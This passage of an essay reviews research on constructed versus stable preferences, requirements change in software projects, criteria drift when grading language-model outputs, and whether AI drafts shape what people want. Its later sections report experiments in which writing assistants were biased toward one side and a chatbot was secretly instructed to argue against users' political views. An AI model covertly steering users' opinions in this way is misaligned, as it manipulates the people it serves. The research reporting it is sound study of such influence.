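The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to discover them. Under this "discovered preference hypothesis," people's first answers in a laboratory are confused because they are still finding out what they want. The market experiments that eventually eliminated preference reversals fit this idea well.

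These results would also fit the idea that traders learned to be consistent about something arbitrary. Ariely and colleagues cite research in which people who bid on gambles adjusted their bids to the market price. In their own auctions, the members of each group converged on a price that began with an arbitrary question. Practice can make someone's answers more consistent whether or not a stable preference lies beneath them. To support Plott's hypothesis over the alternative, an experiment has to show that practice brings people with different starting points to similar answers.

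In *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), Hoeffler and Ariely compared different kinds of practice. They describe a first-time parent buying a pushchair, who notices that some are heavy but doesn't know whether the weight is good, because it adds stability, or bad, because it makes steering harder. A parent who has owned a heavy one is certain the next one will be light.

The experiment again used unpleasant sounds, which differed in loudness, length and the number of points people earned for listening. Each of 84 students first got one of four kinds of practice. Some only read descriptions of the sounds, some also heard them, some made easy choices in which one option was clearly better, and some made hard choices, such as between a loud sound worth more points and a quiet one worth fewer. All the students then made 45 hard choices, heard the sounds they picked, and rated all the sounds.

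Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often students' choices contradicted their final ratings. Contradictions became less common over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had practised on hard choices, which showed no significant trend. Students who had only heard the sounds contradicted their ratings in about 35% of the early choices and 21% of the late ones. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that facing real trade-offs stabilises preferences fastest, though the groups didn't differ significantly in their total number of contradictions.

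The decline may have another cause. The late choices came just before the final ratings, so they would match those ratings better than earlier choices did even if people's preferences were drifting slowly throughout. The study also didn't give people different starting prices, so it can't show whether they were discovering a preference they already had or settling on one.

Students who had practised on easy choices were the most confident in their preferences, and those who had practised on hard ones were the least confident, although Hoeffler and Ariely judged the hard-choice group's preferences to be more stable. The easy choices had probably made the subject seem simple. So an AI system shouldn't give Ana's answers extra weight because she sounds sure of them, particularly if she has only rejected obviously bad drafts so far.

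Plott's idea has a counterpart in consumer research. In 2008 Itamar Simonson argued that his colleagues had taken the constructive view too far. He held that people also have inherent preferences, which can lie dormant until a person finds the right product. For example, someone might be disposed to love a kind of food they have never tasted. James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne, who had helped develop the constructive view, replied that researchers should look more closely at what makes preferences stable.

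I think Simonson is right that a preference can exist before anyone can report it. A nut allergy exists before someone first eats a nut, and some tastes are probably similar. But we can explain almost any later liking this way. If Ana loves the photographs, we can say she was always disposed to love them, and we could have said the same if she had loved a cartoon of a tooth. The idea is testable only if it rules something out, for instance by predicting that she would have come to prefer the photographs whichever page she saw first.

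### When the question gives people information

So far, we have treated different answers to equivalent questions as a sign of instability. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that this inference is often mistaken, because how someone asks a question can give people useful information.

For example, people think better of a medical treatment when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". This difference can be rational, even though the descriptions are equivalent, because speakers tend to mention survival when a treatment saves more people than usual. Someone who hears about survival can reasonably guess that the alternatives are worse. If they already know how well the standard treatment works, the wording shouldn't matter much.

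One experiment tests this kind of explanation directly. Students set salaries for two job applicants who knew an invented programming language called YT.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade average | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Programs written in YT | 10 | 70 |

Students who saw only applicant A offered more than students who saw only B, but students who saw both offered B more. Students who saw only one applicant couldn't know whether 10 YT programs was a lot, and seeing both gave them a better idea. The reversal therefore may not mean that they cared about grades in one case and experience in the other.

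The researchers also asked these students to estimate how many programs the other candidates for the job had written. They then gave those estimates to new students, who each saw only one applicant. The salaries the new students proposed showed the same reversal. So people had changed their minds about what counts as a lot of experience, not about how much experience matters.

This kind of reasoning can even make people's choices circular. Suppose three sound systems differ on three qualities you have never heard of, and each system beats one rival on two of them. If you see two systems at a time, you can reasonably pick the one that wins on more qualities. You will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When researchers offered people choices like this, a third of the participants showed circular preferences that were too regular to be chance. A Bradley–Terry model trained on such choices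 would give all three systems the same score.

This supports part of the first position, since the students could want a competent programmer throughout and still give different answers. But it is a problem for inferring stable values by removing bias. A method like the one Horter and colleagues proposed would give less weight to a choice that looked like a framing effect, even if the wording had told the person something true. McKenzie and colleagues would rather give people the missing information openly. Before asking Ana whether to "drop" the photographs, the system could tell her that most clinics include them and that they slow the page down on old phones.

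The argument works less well for Ariely's keyboard, because a social security number has no bearing on what a keyboard is worth. Yoon and colleagues mention a study in which 34% of participants in one experiment and 15% in another said they considered the number informative, but most did not. McKenzie and colleagues don't claim that people always construct their preferences rationally. They do point out that nobody is obliged to have a preference about everything in advance. If Ana had no view about photographs and formed one sensibly from what she learned from the drafts, the system has no error to correct.

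### How steady people are when they rate AI answers

Consistency in AI training data varies with what people are rating. In PRISM, about 20% of pairs of near-identical items got inconsistent scores, compared with 35.7% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues also studied.

The second figure is misleading because it includes pairs that aren't equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so people should have given them different scores. For the three equivalent pairs, about 71% of ratings were within 15 points of each other, and about 17% were more than 30 points apart. In the worst case, one person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words.

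To explain the inconsistencies in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases where someone had scored an identical answer twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave 87 and then 54 to the AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

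The 57% is the share of non-attitudes among 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues had already picked for being inconsistent, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also classified the cases based on the answer's content. An unstable score counted as a non-attitude if the answer gave people nothing to have a preference about, and as a constructed preference if it raised real considerations that could conflict. Given that rule, it is unsurprising that all the unstable scores for generic content were classified as non-attitudes.

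Carelessness could explain some of these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. This makes carelessness less likely as a general explanation, but someone who is attentive for most of a long task can still hurry through a greeting.

The scores may also have the same problem as Ariely's prices. People have no natural sense of what 50 points for a greeting means, or of what an unpleasant tone is worth in cents. A person could score an answer 87 one day and 54 another, yet prefer it to the same alternative both times. Neither dataset can show whether this happens, because both contain repeated scores but no repeated comparisons between the same two answers.

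### Where preferences hold steady

Preferences are most stable when one option is clearly better. Almost all of Ariely's students ranked the better wine first, whatever their number. This stability reveals little about individual taste, because almost everyone would give the same answer. But much of what RLHF is for involves choices like this. If half the buttons on Ana's page don't work, the system can assume she already prefers a page where they do.

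Familiarity also makes people's answers more stable, although it seems to help more with ranking options than with putting a number on them. The business students knew what a keyboard was but had little idea what they would pay for one. Experience helps most when it includes difficult trade-offs, as it does for the parent who has pushed a heavy pushchair up a hill. People's moral views are also more stable than their choices between faces, though far from perfectly so.

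Preferences are least stable when the options are new or nearly equal, or when people have to use a scale that means nothing to them. Political surveys show that people can lack a stable view even on important public questions. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same questions at different times and found that the answers were only weakly related on several issues. Consistent answers can also mislead, because two raters could each be consistent while using "helpful" to mean different things.

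Most of Ana's wants probably fall between these cases. Her wish for nervous patients to feel welcome may well be stable, since she has years of experience with patients. Her preference for photographs over a plain page is less likely to be stable, because she has no experience with booking pages and both designs are reasonable. The system could check by showing her both pages again a few days later, in the opposite order and without reminding her what she said. If she still wants the photographs, that is some evidence that her preference doesn't depend on which page she saw first. If she doesn't, asking her more questions about the same drafts is unlikely to reveal a stable preference.

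## Whether requirements can be known before there is something to see

Software developers face this question whenever someone commissions a program. A program's requirements are the things it must do and the limits it must keep to, such as "patients can cancel up to a day before" or "the page loads in under two seconds". If all of Ana's preferences about the booking page have already formed, a careful developer should be able to list them, have her sign the list and build what it describes. But if some form only when she sees a page, the list will be incomplete however careful the developer is.

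The specify-first method relies on a list of requirements. Developers write out the list, design the program, write the code and test it, finishing each stage before they start the next. People call this the waterfall model and usually trace it to a 1970 paper by Winston Royce. But Stack Overflow's *Requirements volatility is the core problem of software engineering* (2020) points out that Royce himself thought working this way "is risky and invites failure". Zelkowitz (1988) compared the model with records from 13 NASA projects and concluded that it wasn't very realistic.

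Fred Brooks, who wrote *The Mythical Man-Month*, argued that clients don't know what they want. Watts Humphrey held that nobody fully knows the requirements of a new system until people have used it. That fits the third position better than the second, because a draft would come too early to reveal the requirements. Manny Lehman argued that a program changes the setting it serves. Once patients can book online, Ana's receptionist will answer fewer calls, and Ana may want things from the page that would have been pointless before. ACCU's *Why do requirements change?* similarly argues that organisations seldom buy software just to automate what they already do, so their requirements are partly guesses about how they will work in future.

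The software engineer Barry Boehm, who popularised a phrase for this problem, writes in *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems* (2000) that when developers ask how a new system's screens should look, users generally reply, "I can't tell you, but I'll know it when I see it." Taken literally, this reply suits the first position, since Ana can only recognise the right page if she already has something for it to match. Elsewhere in the report, Boehm and two colleagues go further and deny that there is a complete set of requirements "waiting to be discovered". But their main reason is that users, managers and paying customers bring vague and conflicting ideas and have to negotiate, and a group can lack agreed requirements even if every member knows exactly what they want.

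Boehm's best example is from the early 1980s, when a government organisation ordered a system that would let more than 1,000 people search a large database. The contract required a response in under a second, largely because of surveys of users. After 2,000 pages of requirements had been written, the designers found that this speed would take more than 25 computers to predict what each user would look up, at a cost of nearly $100 million. The developers built a prototype only after that. It showed that a four-second response would satisfy users 90% of the time, and the cost fell to about $30 million.

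Requirements often change. Lane and Boehm (2007), in *When Does Requirements Volatility Stop All Forward Progress?*, cite a survey of 232 projects in which over 78% of respondents reported some change. On average, the changes made the software 32% larger. But people can change requirements before they see a product. Kwan and Berry, in *Specify First or Build First?*, review a study that recorded requirements changes at an Australian software centre: 2 while developers were working out the requirements, 37 during design, 31 during coding and 7 during integration testing. Nearly half came during design, when there was probably little to look at.

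### Seven teams and one product

The best-known experiment on the two methods took place at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1982. Boehm, T. E. Gray and Thomas Seewaldt, who published it in 1984, had seven teams of two or three students spend ten weeks building the same program, which estimated the cost of software projects from published formulas. Four teams had to write a requirements specification and a design specification first. The other three skipped those documents but had to demonstrate a prototype by the halfway point. *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) gives the averages, with quality scored from 0 to 10.

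| Average | Prototyping (3 teams) | Specifying (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 2,064 | 3,391 |
| Hours of work | 325 | 584 |
| Ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| Ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |
| Functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |
| Robustness | 3.89 | 5.13 |

The prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code in about 45% less time, and their programs were easier to use and to learn. The specifying teams' programs did more and were better protected against crashes and lost data. Kwan and Berry describe one likely reason for the difference in size. A specifying team would accept a new feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would agree to add it only if there was time.

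Seven teams are too few to show much about the methods in general, because programmers differ so much. Kwan and Berry mention a 1965 experiment in which one programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience. In Los Angeles, the prototyping teams also had more experience with Pascal, the language they had to use, averaging 18 months compared with 7 for the specifying teams. The product also suited prototyping, since roughly 70% of the code was for the user interface. The course leaders who scored the programs had already reviewed each team's documents or prototype.

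Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, suggest that both methods may succeed because developers writing the final program are thinking carefully about the problem for the second time. If so, the extra thought matters more than having something to look at.

The experiment also had no real client. The formulas were fixed, and the course leaders were judging student work, not buying a program they needed. So it gives some evidence that an early version makes software easier to use, but almost none about whether clients can know their requirements in advance.

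Ravid and Berry (2000), in *A Method for Extracting and Stating Software Requirements*, describe a program built for clients that simulated infrared scenes containing targets and decoys and grew to over 200,000 lines of code. Its future users had trouble saying what they needed, because the system would completely change how they worked and give them tools they had never used. After several frustrating attempts to finish a specification, the developers built a quick prototype, which exposed major misunderstandings and many contradictory requirements. They then threw the prototype away and wrote the real program from scratch.

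Ravid was the project's system engineer, so this is a participant's account with nothing to compare it against. It also doesn't show that the users formed new preferences, because developers can misunderstand people who know exactly what they want.

A broader comparison, which Kwan and Berry also review, covers 29 products from 17 internet software companies in the 1990s. Products that got market feedback earlier tended to be better. But the companies reported the timing from memory, and a well-run company might both release early versions sooner and make better software.

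### What to settle in writing

A demonstration won't show much of what matters about Ana's page, such as whether it stops two patients from booking the same slot at the same moment or encrypts their medical details. Her developer should write these requirements down before starting. Companies building different parts of one system also need to agree in advance exactly how the parts will connect. A client who signs a contract needs a standard for accepting or refusing the work.

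The case for specifying first is particularly strong when mistakes can kill people. Kwan and Berry review a program, written for Britain's Ministry of Defence, that provides operating limits for helicopters on ships. Its engineers wrote the specification in mathematical notation and used proofs to check that it was consistent. This stage found 16% of all the faults with 2.5% of the effort. Testing individual pieces of code found almost the same share but took 25% of the effort. But proofs can't show that a consistent specification describes what the crew needs. Tests of the whole system found another 21.5% of the faults, and most of those came from errors in the requirements.

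Careful specification can also reveal questions nobody has asked. At British Aerospace, two teams specified the same device, which decides whether to send messages over a secure line. One team also had to describe at least the device's security functions in a formal language. That team asked the customer about 60 questions, while the other asked 40. For questions about data, the counts were about 19 and 4. So a client who seems not to know a requirement may just need a more precise question, and for those requirements Ana's developer wouldn't need a draft.

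Another of Kwan and Berry's cases gives qualified support for specifying requirements before building. Berry himself was the client for a drawing program, and he made the developer, Lihua Ou, spend almost five months on requirements instead of the planned two. She wrote 11 versions of a user's manual, which served as the specification. Design, coding and testing then took about four months instead of the planned six, and she finished on time. But Berry had already used prototypes that earlier students had built, which Kwan and Berry acknowledge as the main weakness of the case. He also had 11 versions of the manual to react to, each a kind of draft.

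Kwan and Berry also review an air traffic information system in which the formally specified parts needed 0.12 changes per module after delivery, while the user interface, which had no formal specification, needed 0.27. The interface may have needed more changes because people could see it, rather than because it lacked a formal specification.

Prototypes can also hide requirements. Boehm describes a digital library project whose developers built an impressive viewer for newspapers and other large images. It passed its first review even though the underlying software ran well only on Windows and many of the library's users had Macs or Unix machines. The developers expected versions for those machines soon, but learned they would have to wait a long time, and they dropped the software after wasting a good deal of work. Boehm thinks they could have avoided this by including a representative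 of the Mac or Unix users in the early decisions.

### Choosing a method by risk

Boehm recommends deciding how precisely to specify each requirement based on what could go wrong. Developers should precisely specify requirements that are risky to leave vague, such as a connection between hardware and software, and wait on those that are risky to specify precisely, such as the layout of a screen. He had already built a method around this idea in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (1988), in which a project goes through several rounds of the same four steps.

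1. The developers decide what this round should achieve, what limits apply and what the alternatives are.
2. They compare the alternatives, look for the uncertainties that pose the greatest risk, and choose a way to resolve them.
3. They resolve those uncertainties, perhaps with a prototype or a more detailed specification, and then produce and check the result of the round. Once no major risks remain, they can continue as in the waterfall model.
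4. They plan the next round, then review the results and the plan before starting it.

Boehm measures a risk by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ana will dislike the layout in her contract, and changing it later would take ten hours. The expected loss is six hours, so a two-hour mock-up is worth making if it would prevent most of that. If there is a 5% chance that she will change her mind about the cancellation rule, and changing it would take two hours, the expected loss is six minutes, so the developer should just write the rule down.

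In 1990, five students at Aalborg University tried the spiral model on the same cost-estimation program. Their two teams averaged 7.17 for functionality, 7.84 for robustness, 7.00 for ease of use and 6.00 for ease of learning, all higher than the scores for both methods tried in Los Angeles. But the Aalborg students had better computers and lighter workloads, and had helped design the study. Two of the three people who scored their programs were also their supervisors. Mathiassen and colleagues accept that the absolute scores are hard to compare, and put more weight on how even the Aalborg scores were across the four measures. The students also judged risks mainly by intuition, so the method didn't give them a reliable way to tell which requirements someone would change their mind about.

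AI coding tools make prototypes much cheaper, so Boehm's calculation should now favour building one more often, but they don't make encryption any easier to see. Ravid and Berry noticed that a prototype does things nobody intended, and AI tools may worsen this problem. Their solution is to record, before building the prototype, which features it is supposed to settle. When an AI system generates a whole page from the word "simple", it has to fill in most of the details itself, like the empty grey circles in Ana's draft. If Ana approves the page, she may not be approving all of those details.

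### Grading outputs to find the criteria

People who build products with language models have the same difficulty when they check the models' work. They can't read every output, so they write criteria that a program or another model can apply. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine experienced practitioners do this with a tool called EvalGen. A language model had listed and described up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Its instructions were not to list hashtags. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for automatic checks that matched their marks.

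The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading was also how they worked out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two participants at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes left out the hashtag symbol, writing "Nike" for "#Nike", and began to wonder what the rule against hashtags should cover. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

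Criteria drift is a problem for any system that learns from grades. Suppose someone rejects outputs with one ordinary noun in the first half of a session and accepts them in the second half. A reward model that ignores the order will treat this as random disagreement, even though the person had a clear standard in each half. Consistent grades can also mislead. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades. This made the data look more reliable but reflect that person's opinion less accurately.

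Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before grading. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people who each had at most 40 minutes, most of them working on a task the researchers had chosen. Someone who had spent a year extracting names from tweets might have started with firmer views. Eight of the nine were also pleased that criteria GPT-4 suggested from the instructions alone matched what they wanted. They usually removed some and added one or two of their own. Much of the list was therefore available in advance, and grading mostly changed the rest.

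Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to whatever the model produced. A new model would make different mistakes, which might prompt different criteria. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong. But a teacher who adds a rule about a common mistake may have had the same view of good work all along.

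In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) also found that people discovered criteria bit by bit as they worked through scores. The 12 participants used a language model to score material such as job applications, essays and descriptions of injured patients. One asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Another wanted to change the scoring but said, "I don't know how to phrase this."

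Chopra and colleagues then built Attune, a scoring system that doesn't need criteria at the start. A language model compares records in pairs, and Attune turns the comparisons into scores and derives criteria and rules from them. Users can edit the rules or drag a record to a different score, and Attune then rescores the records to fit. In a study with eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation, participants quickly came to trust the criteria it derived. This is good news if they recognised standards they already held, but they may have adopted Attune's criteria because they had none of their own.

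### New facts, new words and new wants

Some requirements change because people learn a fact. Lane and Boehm's list of causes includes new laws, market trends and new technology, none of which need change what a client ultimately cares about. The $100 million estimate was such a fact, and the customer could have learned it without seeing a prototype.

Other changes state what people already wanted. In one of Chopra and colleagues' examples, a model gave two injured children the highest severity score. One had no pulse and wasn't breathing, while the other had a pulse and was making eye contact. Clinicians had scored the second child 2 out of 4. If a clinician saw the model's scores and added a rule to separate the two cases, we wouldn't conclude that the clinician had only just formed a view.

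A change that clearly reflects a new want is much harder to find. The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns are possible examples, and they gave up a requirement, which DiscoverLLM's simulated users never do. But they may have meant "mostly proper nouns" from the start and written the rule too strictly. Or they may have learned that the model rarely met the stricter rule and settled for what it could do. Ravid and Berry's users are also plausible candidates, since they had never worked with such tools, but the misunderstandings that the prototype exposed could have involved wants they already had.

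Project records can't settle whether requirements can be known in advance, because they usually show when a requirement changed, not what the client had in mind before. Shankar and colleagues got more informative evidence by having participants think aloud. But someone who says "I hadn't thought of that" may have just formed a new preference or just noticed that an existing one applied.

An experiment could separate some of these cases. Researchers could ask half the participants specific questions before showing them any outputs, such as whether the model should list Nike when a tweet contains "#Nike", and ask the other half only after grading. If both groups gave similar answers, and the first group kept to theirs after grading, most people probably needed a more specific question rather than outputs to look at. If the first group abandoned their answers after seeing outputs, without learning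 any new facts about the task, that would be better evidence that grading changes what people want. Researchers would also need to let people answer "I don't know", since the question might otherwise prompt them to make up a preference.

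## Whether a draft reveals a preference or implants one

Ana asked for photographs after seeing a plain page with empty grey circles. If the draft helped her notice something she already wanted, a different first draft would probably have led her to much the same page, perhaps more slowly. If the circles gave her the idea, a different draft would probably have led her to a different page, and whoever chose the draft partly decided what she would want.

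### The first-draft test

Researchers could turn the earlier comparison between two copies of Ana into a real experiment by recruiting 200 clinic owners like her who have never commissioned a booking page. Each owner would first write down what they want, with "I don't know" as an acceptable answer. Half the owners, chosen at random, would then see a first draft with no photographs, and the other half would see one with photographs on 40% of the screen. All of them could ask for changes until they were satisfied.

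Suppose photographs cover an average of 12% of the screen in the first group's finished pages and 20% in the second group's. The drafts were 40 percentage points apart and the finished pages are 8 points apart, so a fifth of the original gap remains. A fraction near zero would suggest that the drafts revealed preferences, while a fraction near one would suggest, but not prove, that the drafts implanted them.

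Asking for changes is tiring, so an owner might stop when the page is good enough and finish near the first draft without having come to prefer it. The researchers should show every owner two unlabelled pages made by other people, one from each group, and ask which they would rather have. If both groups choose alike, the first draft affected the finished page but probably not what the owners wanted. If the owners who began with photographs choose the page with more photographs more often than the other group does, the first draft probably changed what they wanted. By then everyone has seen both kinds of page, so a difference in information is a less likely explanation.

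The written statements would help show whether the draft gave an owner a first view about photographs or replaced one the owner already had.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment close to this design. In it, 1,501 people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a political proposition. An AI model wrote another paragraph from their answers, and they edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written. As the title indicates, readers formed different impressions from the two versions, which suggests that editing hadn't removed all trace of the AI's draft. The writers may have stopped editing too early. Unlike Ana, they had already put their opinions into their own words before they saw a draft.

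### One design or three

People also judge a design differently when they have nothing to compare it with. In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006), Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues had 48 students and recent graduates try paper mock-ups of a screen for controlling a house's heating. The three designs had the same functions but used dials, drop-down lists or sliding timelines. Twelve people saw all three, and the other 36 each saw only one.

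| Average rating out of 10 | Seen alone | Seen with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Dials | 9.08 | 8.13 |
| Lists | 8.83 | 8.39 |
| Timelines | 7.92 | 6.89 |

The differences for the dials and the timelines were statistically significant, and the difference for the lists narrowly missed significance. In the sessions the researchers analysed in detail, people who saw only the timelines made an average of about two negative comments, while people who saw all three designs made about five on the timelines alone.

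None of the 36 people who saw one design rejected it, while three of the 12 who saw all three rejected one of them. Each of those 12 people had three designs to reject, so the comparison is between no rejections in 36 viewings and three in 36, a difference that could easily be chance.

Tohidi and colleagues think people are reluctant to criticise a single design because they assume its makers are committed to it. Seeing several designs may also have helped people notice flaws in each. Neither explanation means that people came to prefer the design they saw. But a system that learned from their ratings would still infer that one group loved dials, another loved lists and a third moderately liked timelines.

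Seeing three designs didn't lead people to make more substantial suggestions, which surprised the researchers. If Ana saw three booking pages, she would probably find it easier to say which one was wrong, but no easier to think of a fourth.

### Getting stuck on an example

Design fixation is the tendency to stay too close to an early idea. In a 1991 study by David Jansson and Steven Smith, designers who were given an example solution along with the problem tended to copy its features, including flaws that the instructions had told them to avoid. AI-generated images may make this worse. In 2024 Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues had 60 people sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar after seeing an example. Those who used an AI image generator stayed closer to the example than those who worked without help, and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas.

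Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, tested whether the order of work matters. They asked 33 people who weren't professional designers to make five trial advertisements for a magazine and then a final one. The serial group got feedback after each trial. The parallel group made three trials before getting any feedback, then made two more. Both groups had the same total time and amount of feedback.

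Independent raters judged each serial designer's advertisements to be more alike than each parallel designer's, with average similarity ratings of 3.25 and 2.78 on a seven-point scale. One serial designer said, "I pretty much stuck with the same idea." When the final advertisements ran online, the parallel group's got 445 clicks per million showings, compared with 398 for the serial group's. Experts also preferred the parallel group's work, giving it 24.4 points out of 50, compared with 21.7 for the serial group's.

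The gains are modest, and the reason for them is unclear. Designers who made more varied advertisements didn't get more clicks or higher ratings, so the parallel group may have done better because it could compare feedback on several designs at once. The groups also reacted differently to the feedback. Nearly half the serial group took it as negative, while nobody in the parallel group did.

These people were all making designs, whereas Ana only has to judge them, so the findings apply more directly to her AI assistant. If it makes one page and keeps revising it in response to her complaints, it is working like the serial group. Kim and colleagues found that an ordinary language model usually works that way.

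### Liking what you have chosen

Choosing a draft may make Ana like it more. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and then rate the products again. They tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Ana's true rating is 6.5 out of 10 for a page with photographs and 5.5 for a plain one, but the ratings she gives vary a little each time. At first, she happens to give both a 6. Asked to choose, she will probably pick the photographs, because she does like them more. When she rates the pages again, her most likely scores are 6.5 and 5.5. The one-point gap appears after her choice, but only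 because her first ratings didn't show it. Chen and Risen confirmed that the gap also appears when people rate everything twice before choosing, so the choice can't have caused it.

Researchers have since found ways around Chen and Risen's objection. One is to subtract the gap that appears when the choice comes last. Another is to have people make a choice that can't reflect an existing preference. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) had people choose between two holiday destinations that they believed were flashing on a screen too quickly to read, when the screen was actually showing nonsense. People still gave a higher rating afterwards to the destination they thought they had chosen, but not when a computer had made the choice. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hadar Enisman and colleagues, limited to studies that avoid the objection, found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

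So choosing does seem to change liking, though by less than the early studies implied. The change can also last, as Sharot's group found it again two and a half to three years after people had chosen between destinations. In the job experiments by Simon and colleagues, by contrast, people's ratings of features such as a private office mostly returned to their earlier levels within a week. Ana could therefore still like the page she chose after she stops thinking that photographs matter much in general.

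According to research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), choosing changes preferences most often when they are initially weak or uncertain. Ana's view of photographs on the first day fits that description. If she picks the better of two drafts and the system then asks how much she likes it, part of her answer may come from having picked it.

### Writing with an AI's suggestions

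Experiments on writing assistants provide the most direct evidence that AI drafts can change what people think. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that the researchers had biased toward one side. People who used the assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's bias, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

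*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) gives the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. For some of them, an AI assistant repeatedly suggested sentence endings that argued for the tests. Their opinions ended up almost half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone.

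New information can't fully explain the shift, because another group read the same arguments as a list before writing and their opinions moved less. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who never accepted a suggestion. But those people chose not to accept any, so they may have differed from the others before they started.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with the biased assistant moved from their earlier answers towards the assistant's side, while people who wrote alone didn't move. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards made a difference. About three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and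 balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. An opinionated assistant made suggestions while people were still working out what to say, and these made some ideas feel more natural to pursue. People then rewrote the suggestions in their own tone and tied them to their own experiences, which made the assistant's framing harder to separate from their own. The study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect, but something similar could happen when Ana spends an hour adjusting a page that began as somebody else's idea.

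Nobody has shown that these shifts last. The experiments measured opinions soon after people finished writing, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the studies weren't designed to identify why opinions shifted. People may have inferred their opinion from what they had just written, or the assistant's arguments may have still been fresh in their minds.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

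A much longer experiment suggests that this kind of influence has limits. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

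Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the shift was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points, or 0.36 standard deviations on the same scale.

Part of the reason is that people rarely saw the covert arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even for people who did get such a conversation, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert messages were also short, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 for the open messages.

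The situations in these studies differed from those in the writing experiments, which may explain the different results. On five-point scales, eight weeks of hints moved opinions by 0.05 points, one open conversation by 0.49, and a biased writing assistant by almost half a point. People using the writing assistant were thinking hard about the issue when the suggestions appeared, whereas someone asking for help with a budget could ignore a passing remark about basic income. Velez and colleagues found something in between when they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.10 three weeks later.

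Ana's situation is closer to the writing experiments, because she looks directly at the draft and has to decide what to do with it.

Political opinions are only a partial guide to tastes, however. Most people have heard arguments about the death penalty before, and many identify with a side. Few feel that way about the layout of a booking page, so a draft might change their preferences more easily. On the other hand, someone can hold a mistaken opinion about fracking for years without it affecting them, while Ana will hear from her patients if the page is bad. A draft also just shows her some possibilities and leaves out the rest, without arguing for any of them.

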